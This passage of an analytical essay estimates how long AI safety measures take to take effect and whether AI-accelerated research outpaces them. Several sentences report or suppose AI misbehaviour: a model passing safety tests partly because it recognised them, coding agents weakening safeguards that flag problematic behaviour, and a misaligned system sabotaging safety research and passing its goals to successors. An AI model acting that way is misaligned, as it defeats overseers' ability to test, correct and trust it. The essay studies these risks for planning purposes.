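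| Making a topic attractive to existing AI researchers | Event to rise in preprints | 2 to 6 months | Measured, though ChatGPT was also a new tool |
| Making a topic attractive to existing AI researchers | Event to rise in conference papers | 1 to 3 years | Measured, same case |
| Training on written principles | First paper to released model | 3 months | Measured, one company |
| Fixing a known fault in a model's behaviour | Published problem to improved model | 4 to 6 months | Measured, but the fix may be narrow |
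| Retraining people with technical skills | Start of training to first contribution | 3 to 9 months | Estimate |
| Redirecting an existing safety team | Old agenda to new agenda | About 1 year | Reported by two teams |
| Using interpretability in audits | First paper to use before a release | Up to 25 months | Measured, two methods |
| Making chips scarcer | Export rule to more efficient model | About 27 months | Measured, but the cause is disputed |
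| Building a security feature into chips | Decision to half of chips in use | 3 to 5 years | Estimate |
| Training new researchers | Start of graduate school to doctorate | About 6 years | Typical for American doctorates |
| Developing basic theory | Proposal to partial solution on paper | 7 years | Measured, one case |

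## Whether AI assistance shortens the lags

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so the research lags in the previous section may already be getting shorter. How much shorter depends on which stages AI can speed up. If the stages follow one another, the total lag is the sum of each stage's duration divided by its own speed-up:

total lag = d₁/s₁ + d₂/s₂ + … + dₙ/sₙ

Here *d* is how long a stage takes without AI, and *s* is how many times faster it goes with AI. If AI doesn't affect a stage, *s* is 1 and the stage still takes *d*.

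Take an invented safeguard that needs 18 months, and suppose AI makes the first two stages five times faster.

| Stage | Without AI | Speed-up | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the problem | 3 months | 5 | 0.6 months |
| Research | 6 months | 5 | 1.2 months |
| Testing | 3 months | 1 | 3 months |
| Review and adoption | 6 months | 1 | 6 months |
| Total | 18 months | 1.67 | 10.8 months |

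The total lag falls by only 40%, because testing, review and adoption take as long as before. These stages made up half of the original lag and now make up 83%. Even if AI made the first two stages instantaneous, the developers would save only another 1.8 months, less than the two months they would save by cutting review and adoption from six months to four. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits the gain from adding processors.

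The rule also applies within a stage. If AI does half of a research project ten times faster and people do the other half at their old speed, the project goes only 1.8 times faster. One can't infer much about a lag from a report that AI makes programmers ten times faster without knowing how much of the work is programming.

AI has little effect on how long a legislature takes to pass a law. California's SB 53 took a year. If a law took that long and then prompted six months of research, making the research five times faster would cut the total from 18 months to 13.2.

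### Measuring a lag in AI progress

A shorter lag doesn't help if faster AI progress brings the danger forward by even more. The progress-adjusted lag, which accounts for this, is the calendar lag multiplied by how many times faster AI is advancing than in a stated earlier period. If AI advances twice as fast as in that period, the 10.8 months in the example would bring as much progress as 21.6 months did then. That is more than the original 18 months, so the safeguard would arrive sooner by the calendar but at a later point in AI's development.

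Suppose that a dangerous capability is 36 months away at the old pace. A safeguard begun today would have been ready 18 months earlier. At the doubled pace, the capability arrives in 18 months, and the safeguard is ready only 7.2 months before it.

AI helps steering only if it shortens the steering lag by a larger factor than progress speeds up. In the example, the lag shrinks by a factor of 1.67, so AI helps only if progress speeds up by less than that.

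| Pace of AI progress, compared with before | Progress-adjusted lag of the 10.8 months | Longest calendar lag that would be no worse than before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 months | 18 months |
| 1.3 | 14.0 months | 13.8 months |
| 1.67 | 18 months | 10.8 months |
| 2 | 21.6 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 32.4 months | 6 months |

If AI progressed twice as fast, the lag would cover at least as much progress as before even if research were instantaneous, because testing, review and adoption alone take nine months. Safety researchers would still be better off using AI. Without it, their 18-month lag would cover 36 months of progress at the original pace, compared with 21.6 months if they used it.

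AI assistance would shorten the lag more for projects that consist mostly of research. Debate, a method of supervising AI by having two systems argue, took seven years to get from a proposal to a partial theoretical answer. Adding the same nine months for testing and adoption makes the lag 93 months. A fivefold speed-up of the research would cut it to 25.8 months, during which 51.6 months of progress would occur at the doubled pace. The pace would have to rise 3.6-fold to cancel the gain. AI assistance might therefore help most with the slow theoretical work that companies have been dropping because it takes too long. It is uncertain whether AI can speed up all of that work fivefold, but proving theorems is one of the things current systems do best.

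The calendar lag is still the right measure when the deadline is a date, such as an election or the end of a grant. For a deadline set by what AI can do, the pace of progress may also change during the wait, and the adjustment should then use the average pace. If the pace rose steadily from two to four times the old pace over those 10.8 months, it would average three times the old pace, and the progress-adjusted lag would be 32.4 months.

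### How much faster AI is advancing

The most detailed outside estimate of the pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff had access to internal information at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to the end of October, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

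In the table above, steering gains at a pace of 1.3 and loses badly at 3, so the estimate is too wide to show even whether AI assistance has helped or hurt in the example. On this estimate, a loss is somewhat more likely than a gain, since the central figure of 2 is above the break-even pace.

The main public evidence is an index, devised by Epoch AI, that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

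A separate analysis by Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress has accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures of AI capability. The acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores jumped once and then climbed two to three times as fast as those of other models. This makes it more plausible that progress can change pace, but the apparent cause was a new type of model rather than AI doing research. Several other curves fitted the data well, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise rate.

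The result depends a good deal on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could suggest the old rate of progress with a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos. Anthropic's internal models make that reading much harder to defend. The result also exceeded the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year.

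METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not contribute, but it cited no decisive evidence for the role of AI, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The progress-adjusted lag is the same whatever the cause, since a safeguard has less time either way. But the cause affects how much safety researchers gain, because they can use the same AI assistants as their colleagues, whereas a new training method that raises benchmark scores may not help them at all.

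Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the pace will last. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

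The benchmarks could overstate or understate progress. Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on some of them, and it is uncertain how well scores on well-specified tasks reflect ability in the wider world. If a dangerous capability depends on less well-specified work, it may be approaching more slowly than the index suggests.

### How much faster researchers work

A doubling of progress implies that researchers have become much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

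AI models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find more efficient methods. Suppose each contributes half of normal progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, total progress doubles only when the other half goes three times as fast, since

½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

If better methods contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

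Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments)

To triple the rate with the same computers, a company needs nine times as much labour. The range of two to three for the rate therefore becomes four to nine for labour. Cotra then adjusts for faster research using up the easier ideas sooner, and tentatively estimates about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

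Given these figures, the fivefold speed-up in the example seems plausible for researchers' own work, but under the same model it seems optimistic for the research stage as a whole. Five times the labour with the same computers yields discoveries only √5, or about 2.2, times as fast. If that applied to the first two stages of the example, they would take four months instead of 1.8, and the total would be 13 months. At a doubled pace, that is enough time for what would previously have been 26 months of progress.

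Other evidence suggests a gain that is large but smaller than Cotra's. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per person per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put the same figure into several economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

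OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives more detail on which tasks AI can do, estimating how often OpenAI's agents finished a research task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures.

| Type of task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
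| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | — | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | — | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI cautions that the rise since March may not reflect better models, because researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. The contrast between the last two rows is the main result in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

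A success rate is not a speed-up, but a rough calculation connects them. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and the researcher has to redo every failure from the beginning. With 46% success, the average task takes

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours

of the researcher's time, a speed-up of 1.4. With 79% success the speed-up is 2.7, and with 25% it is less than 1.1. This is probably too pessimistic, since a failed attempt often contains useful work and agents can make many attempts while people sleep. OpenAI's researchers clearly find the agents valuable. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and in a survey the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents.

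In this calculation, the time a person spends checking each result would limit the speed-up even if the agents were perfect. Half an hour of checking would limit it to a factor of six, and two hours would limit it to 1.5.

### Whether safety research speeds up as much

Nobody has published a good comparison of how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety research may gain less because safety is harder to measure. An agent that tries to make a model better at mathematics can run a test after each change and keep what works, but an agent that tries to make a model honest has no equally reliable test, because a model may hide its misbehaviour. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in Anthropic's existing tests partly because it recognised them. If a test is misleading, faster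 research can produce a model that passes it sooner without making the model safer.

On the other hand, some safety research needs less computing power than capabilities research, so it could gain more from the same assistants. In a version of Cotra's model where labour has a weight of 0.8 and computing power 0.2, ten times the labour makes research 6.3 times as fast, compared with 3.2 times with equal weights. The speedup would presumably be closer to 6.3 for theory and experiments on small models, and closer to 3.2 for tests of a safeguard on the largest models, which may matter most.

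Some safety tasks also resemble the ones that agents already do well. Looking for problems in a training run is a form of monitoring, and Chan and colleagues note that agents leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's. AI tools could help people audit it. But faster research also produces more code, experiments and decisions to review. Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves the "oversight gap", and they think automation could widen or narrow it. If people use the time they save to make models more capable, the need for oversight also grows.

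Their paper proposes 14 measures for tracking AI research automation and its effects. The easiest measures for comparing safety with capabilities research are tests of how well AI performs each, and surveys that ask staff how much AI speeds them up. Surveys can mislead, as the gap between Anthropic employees' estimates and METR's earlier measurement of coding uplift suggests. Randomised trials would be more reliable but take much more effort. Companies could also record how researchers divide their time and how they allocate computing power, and report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence.

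According to Bot Mutiny, METR planned to check one such figure, the split of Anthropic's computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. That leaves a large gap in the evidence, because equally good assistants won't speed up both kinds of research equally if one gets most of the computing power needed to run them.

OpenAI reports that its contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise among the research areas it tracks. It attributes the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a security incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So management can increase safety work considerably within months by moving people, whether or not AI makes each of them faster. The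 measure is a proxy for where researchers put their effort, and it doesn't show how fast they work or count useful results.

The comparison matters less for a short project like the invented safeguard than for long research. If AI speeds up safety research only 2.5-fold instead of fivefold, the safeguard takes 12.6 months instead of 10.8, and the theoretical work on debate takes 42.6 months instead of 25.8. If the pace of progress also doubled, the debate work would lose nearly all of its gain, because 42.6 months would bring as much progress as 85 months at the old pace, close to the original lag of 93 months.

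### Where the delay moves

When AI speeds up the early stages of research, work can pile up at later ones. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., September 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu et al. conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking.

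For someone who works 45 hours a week, saving seven is a speed-up of about 1.2, far below the figures from AI companies. Even 1.2 may be too high, because the scientists reported the savings themselves and two of the organisations behind the survey sell or develop AI. But the speed-up may be larger for AI researchers, who can do most of their experiments on a computer. The survey covers science generally, where many people work with cells, patients or instruments that AI can't easily speed up.

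A growing backlog is worse than the simple rule implies, because it can make a stage that AI hasn't sped up take longer than before. Suppose AI finds 500 software flaws a month and programmers can fix 100. After a year there are 4,800 unfixed flaws. If programmers fix them in the order they were found, a flaw found that day will wait four years, even though each repair takes no longer than before.

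Software security has started to show this pattern. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the others may have been fixed without an update to the ledger, and many reports were probably recent.

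Money and staff can shorten the queue. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). Fixing the most dangerous flaws first also helps. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. If programmers knew which ones, they would have to hurry with only seven of the 500 flaws a month in the example. Usually they have to guess. AI could help them guess better or write the repairs, but someone still has to test and install each repair.

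AI-designed proteins take longer to become medicines. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code, with specialised biology models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs attached to their intended targets in laboratory tests, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). Attaching to a target is an early step towards a medicine. It takes years of trials to establish that a protein is also safe, reaches the right part of the body and improves a patient's health. If laboratory work takes four of the 12 years needed to develop a drug, the drug would still take eight years even if AI did all of that work overnight.

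Better designs could also shorten the search by making more candidates succeed. Companies would then run fewer trials of drugs that don't work, although a successful trial would take as long as before. In an emergency, the time saved in the laboratory could be very valuable if a government had already arranged the trials and factories, as the American government did for Covid-19 vaccines while testing was under way.

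People could also hand testing and review to AI, which would shorten the stages that now account for most of the lag. This is already reasonable for some work, such as formal mathematical proofs. A computer can check a proof quickly, so people need only confirm that the theorem describes the system they care about. That could help programmes such as ARIA's Safeguarded AI, which aims for proof-based guarantees. Most safety work has no such checker, and an AI reviewer may share the faults of the system it reviews or have some reason to hide them. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. A company that relied on such agents to approve one another's work would save time but have less reason to trust the result.

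### Adoption has its own speed limits

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue that faster research would not make society adopt AI much faster. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the spread of those products. Products spread slowly because people and organisations have to adapt to them. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first power stations because they first had to redesign their buildings and the flow of work around electric motors.

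Narayanan and Kapoor also see a limit on how fast developers can learn from use. Mistakes in driving or medicine can kill people, so companies introduce AI gradually in these fields and gain experience only as fast as they expand its use. Simulations can replace some of that experience but can't include problems nobody has thought of. Regulators and customers who demand evidence slow deployment further, often for good reasons.

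If they are right, the limits apply to safeguards as well as to AI's other products. A hospital that takes three years to adopt an AI system for reading scans won't necessarily adopt a tool for monitoring that system any sooner. Chan and colleagues similarly think that institutions take years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and that governments under pressure may adopt rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce. They also accept that rapid progress could make politicians pay attention sooner. The EU's ban on nudification apps shows that public alarm can shorten a decision. In both cases, the shorter wait comes from attention or alarm rather than from AI doing the legislators' work.

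AI companies, however, can adopt a safety method without waiting for the wider economy, as Anthropic did with training on written principles. The factory owners' problem hardly arises when the company that invents a safeguard also runs the model. The company still has to test the safeguard and choose to use it, but that involves a few hundred people rather than millions.

Capabilities research can take the same shortcut, because a company can use a more powerful model for its own research as soon as it has trained one. The slow spread of AI through the economy therefore gives little protection against a danger that arises inside the laboratory, though it does give more time to deal with job losses. Steering inside the laboratory depends on whether the company tests and adopts safeguards as quickly as it adopts better research assistants.

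The lags matter most for defences against misuse. An attacker may need only one copy of a capable model, while air filters have to go into thousands of buildings and software fixes have to reach every vulnerable computer. The speed limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore slow defenders much more than attackers. AI that finds new defences faster does little to reduce this disadvantage unless someone also pays to install them.

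## What steering is worth if its effect is partial or late

With a distributed lag, part of the effect of steering comes early. This counts against premise 4 of the case against steering, which is that steering is worth little if it hasn't taken full effect when transformative AI arrives. To estimate how much of the effect will arrive in time, one can average the share of the response that would be complete at each possible arrival date for AI, weighting each date by its probability.

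Suppose, with invented odds, that AI has a 50% chance of arriving in two years, a 25% chance of arriving in five and a 25% chance of arriving in 20. A gradual response starts with a delay of *d* years in which nothing happens. After that, half of it arrives within *m* years, half of the remainder within another *m* years, and so on. If AI arrives in *T* years, the share complete by then is

1 − 2^(−(T − d)/m)

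The table applies the formula to a software method with a six-month delay and a one-year median, and to a patent-like response with a one-year delay and the 3.7-year median from Popp's energy patents. It doesn't apply the formula to the drug-like response, because that response has no effect for ten years and then takes full effect at once.

| AI arrives in | Probability | Software method | Patent-like response | Drug-like response |
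|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 65% | 17% | 0% |
| 5 years | 25% | 96% | 53% | 0% |
| 20 years | 25% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Expected share | | 81% | 46% | 25% |

For the patent-like response, the expected share is 0.5 × 17% + 0.25 × 53% + 0.25 × 97%, or about 46%. The 20-year case contributes more than half of that, and all of the expected share for the drug-like response. Using a single arrival date would be misleading. The average under these odds, 7.25 years, gives 69% for the patent-like response and nothing for the drug-like one.

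### Why the share in time is not the value

The software method has the largest expected share under almost any odds, and the drug-like response has a larger share than the patent-like one only if transformative AI is nearly certain to arrive in 20 years. But the share doesn't include how much good each measure does once complete. Suppose the complete patent-like response is worth twice as much as the software method, and the drug-like one four times as much.

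| Odds of 2, 5 and 20 years | Software method | Patent-like response | Drug-like response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 71% in time, worth 0.71 | 26% in time, worth 0.53 | 5% in time, worth 0.20 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 81% in time, worth 0.81 | 46% in time, worth 0.92 | 25% in time, worth 1.00 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 95% in time, worth 0.95 | 76% in time, worth 1.52 | 60% in time, worth 2.40 |

The order of the three measures now reverses between the first row and the last. With the original odds they are nearly equal, so a funder would need a fairly accurate estimate of each one's value to choose between them.

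These figures also assume that half of a response is worth half as much as all of it, but it could be worth more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models safety research as knowledge that reduces the danger from every later AI system by the same proportion. In its main scenario, the chance of losing control of AI is 75% if development goes at full speed. Under the model's formula, knowledge that halves the danger throughout would lower this chance to 50%. Twice as much knowledge would halve the danger again and lower the chance to 29%. The first half of the knowledge therefore provides 25 of the 46 percentage points of total reduction.

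Partial measures can be valuable even when they fall short of a threshold. In the standard epidemic model, a disease that each patient passes to 1.4 other people eventually infects about 51% of the population. If air filters in every building cut transmission by 40%, each patient would infect only 0.84 others, and the outbreak would die out. With half the filters, each patient would infect 1.12 others. The disease would still spread, but it would infect only about 21% of the population, almost 60% fewer people than with no filters.

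Premise 4 is more plausible for safeguards that are only as good as their weakest point. If an AI system needs just one unprotected computer to copy itself to, securing 90% of a company's computers may achieve little. To defend the premise in general, one would have to show that most AI safeguards are like this.

### Effects that come after AI arrives

The calculation assigns no value to anything that arrives after AI, which understates the value of steering if the transition takes years. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses an example in which 18 months pass between an Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI. If steering could still help throughout those 18 months, the expected share for the patent-like response would rise from 46% to 59%. If AI arrived in two years, the same extension would raise the share from 17% to 37%.

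The transition could last longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if AI systems don't rapidly improve themselves. Some of the resulting problems would presumably appear only near the end of that decade. A defence started today that takes ten years to develop would be ready for them even if the decade began two years from now.

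The value of a late safeguard depends on when the danger occurs. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month transition, because the most capable systems are the most dangerous and arrive last. A method that halved the danger from the first day would cut the risk from 75% to 50%. The same method arriving about 15 months into the transition would still cut it to 58%, about two thirds of the reduction. Gan assumed this timing rather than measured it. If the danger were concentrated at the beginning, the late method would be worth much less.

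Unfinished research can also be useful, because later AI systems may finish it. According to an August 2026 report from the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. The models could do this because people had already defined the problem and a way to score answers. So a grant that has produced only good problems and reliable tests by the time AI automates research may still have a large effect, if people can trust the AI systems that take over the work.

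Some work pays off only if AI takes a long time to arrive. It costs less than it seems to if the funder can stop paying once AI arrives. With the invented odds, a ten-year project would run for two years half the time, five years a quarter of the time and the full ten years otherwise, an average of 4.75 years. The funder gets a 25% chance of success for an average of 47.5% of the full budget. Each dollar then buys about half as much as it would with no deadline, but the project may still be a good investment if the result is valuable enough.

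### When early decisions can't be undone

The strongest argument for premise 4 is that the first months of the transition might settle the outcome permanently. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and don't think companies are on track to align one with the goals they intend. They fear that a company will then use a misaligned system to develop its successors. Such a system could sabotage safety research and train the next model to share its goals. A good safety method that arrived a year later might be useless, because the company would be relying on the misaligned system to apply it.

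Early decisions could also be irreversible even if AI does what its owners want. Forethought worries that a few people could use AI to seize control of most of the world's resources, or that someone could hand power to AI systems trained on hastily chosen values. In either case, people who later discovered a better approach might lack the power to adopt it.

The possibility that the outcome is fixed early reduces the value of late effects in proportion to its probability. If there is a 60% chance that the outcome is fixed before a safeguard arrives, the safeguard keeps 40% of the value it would otherwise have. Concluding that late effects are worth little requires near certainty that the outcome will be fixed early.

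The argument from irreversibility also applies only to late effects. It makes early partial effects more valuable, since nothing later could replace them. If only 17% of the patent-like response occurs within two years, irreversibility is a reason to find measures that have more of their effect by then and to start them sooner, rather than to give up on steering.

### Which timelines offer the most leverage

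The calculations so far treat a given improvement as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought questions this in a note comparing full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It calls a strategy's expected impact in one of these cases "leverage". To choose a strategy, one multiplies its leverage in each case by the probability of that case.

People often argue that short timelines offer more leverage because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought accepts both points but adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two of its researchers therefore estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future in each case, assuming there is no takeover. The table shows one researcher's estimates. Each probability is conditional on success in the rows above it.

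| Requirement | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people in power with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| No later failure to reflect on values or bargain over them | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

(Forethought gives the last figure as 14%, but the four estimates multiply to 16%.) The other researcher was much more pessimistic, with 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%, but also put 2035 highest. In the 2027 case, both worry that rapid progress would make it easier for a small group to seize power. In the 2045 case, they think China is more likely to lead in AI, and they consider extreme concentration of power much more likely under Chinese than under American dominance. Readers who disagree about that would get a different ranking.

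By these estimates, a successful outcome is worth about 30% to 50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition. They would be scarce in 2027, and many of them have close ties to the companies now in the lead. For funders the reverse is probably true, because new organisations need time to hire and train people before they can use much money. Funders' money would also have more time to grow. The community Forethought has in mind has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and at that rate its resources would grow two- to sixfold in eight years. Slower progress would also make it more likely that funders could pay for trustworthy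 AI systems of roughly human ability to do safety research, a workforce they could expand much faster than a human one.

Forethought tentatively concludes that work to prevent a takeover has the most leverage if AI research is automated in two to ten years, with direct work best suited to the early part of that range and funding to the later part. Efforts to improve the future in other ways have the most leverage if automation takes more than ten years, mainly because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover and benefit from them. Most steering by incentives is funding, which is a reason to judge grants and prizes partly by what they would achieve in the 2030s.

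The two researchers call several of their numbers guesses and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the short timeline first. The note dates from January 2026, before several forecasters moved their dates forward. Those forecasts affect the final decision but not leverage. If someone considers the 2027 case twice as likely as the 2035 case, the short case comes out ahead even with the same reduction in risk, because a factor of two outweighs a factor of 1.5.

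### Preparing now and building later

Delaying a project can sometimes be better than starting it now, even if the project is slow. With the invented odds, a ten-year project that started two years from now would still finish before the 20-year date, and the funder would spend nothing if AI arrived before the project began. The chance of success would stay at 25%, but the funder would pay for an average of 3.25 years of work instead of 4.75. A realistic forecast spreads the probability over many dates, so waiting would reduce the chance of finishing in time, though perhaps not by much.

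Another reason to wait, according to Fist and colleagues, is that AI may make some defences far cheaper. Their example is formal verification, which means mathematically proving that software has certain properties, such as resistance to particular attacks. Doing this for all critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive today, but it may suddenly become affordable as AI gets better at long programming tasks. Suppose the job takes three years and $100 million with today's tools, but six months and $10 million with the tools of two years from now. Waiting two years would then get it done six months sooner, for a tenth of the price.

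This works only if people prepare in the meantime. If officials need 18 months to arrange the purchase and start only when the tools are ready, the job takes four years instead of two and a half. Fist and colleagues therefore recommend reforming purchasing early and building ways to measure AI capabilities so that governments know when to act.

They argue more broadly that the order of inventions can matter as much as which inventions people make. The same AI ability can help an attacker find a flaw in a hospital's software or help the hospital fix it, so it matters a great deal who can use it first. They expect AI to progress fastest in fields where knowledge is easy to put into a form AI can process, people can check solutions quickly, and nothing slows deployment. A government can influence the order by changing these conditions, for example by releasing scientific data that would help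 train defensive systems.

Fist and colleagues hope that monitoring the most advanced models will provide an "adaptation buffer", a period between the first sign of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. They don't say how long this buffer would last, but the AI Futures Project's estimate that China is four to eight months behind the United States in AI capabilities is a rough guide. That is enough time to fix many software flaws but not to install air filters in most public buildings.

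Preparing now and building later therefore suits cybersecurity better than defences against engineered diseases. Fist and colleagues describe parts of biosecurity as favouring the attacker, since ultraviolet lamps and similar defences would probably spread more slowly than the worst pandemics. They still want to develop those defences, but they also want to restrict access to dangerous materials, for instance by having DNA synthesis companies screen the sequences ordered and verify their customers. Screening is useful because it can work before the other defences are in place.

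### Slowing AI instead of speeding up steering

The other way to get more of an effect in time is to make AI arrive later. The formula for the share depends only on the difference between *T* and *d*, so postponing AI by a year helps a gradual response exactly as much as removing a year of initial delay. The table shows the effects of different changes under the original odds. Halving the response time means halving the median for the first two responses and the ten-year delay for the third.

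| Change | Software method | Patent-like response | Drug-like response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 46% | 25% |
| Halve the response time | 94% | 60% | 50% |
| Postpone AI by 1 year | 91% | 55% | 25% |
| Postpone AI by 10 years | 100% | 92% | 100% |

Delaying transformative AI gives every measure more time, including ones nobody has thought of yet, whereas speeding up one measure helps only that measure. Slower AI progress also reduces the progress-adjusted lag, even if the calendar lag stays the same. However, one extra year doesn't help the drug-like response.

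The idea has gained support inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says society may need "the option to buy time" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. The signatories say competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, major developers backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow down, though policymakers' reactions were mixed (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). Amodei's second essay on the subject proposes a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

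The AI Futures Project lists four ways to slow development within one country. A government could:

- pause improvements to the most advanced models
- require companies to spend minimum shares of their computing power on customers and on published safety research, for example 70% and 25%
- let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research
- cap the risk of an existential catastrophe that each company may create, for example at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors

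The group estimates that the United States could gain about a year by acting alone. If American progress stopped, China would need about that long to catch up, since much of its progress comes from American models and discoveries. An international agreement could gain years or even decades. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group presents as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, while letting people keep using today's AI.

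A slowdown of this kind would help much more with safety than with jobs. In the 2040 scenario, only 8% of Americans are still in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Policies that steer AI towards complementing workers would therefore gain little time.

### Whether extra time makes AI safer

In Gan's model, a delay helps only if people learn enough during it, so it could be worth a great deal or almost nothing. The danger of running a powerful AI system grows with every month of use, while the danger of developing a stronger one depends on the size of the advance. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months. Without safety research, this increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, so the total risk rises.

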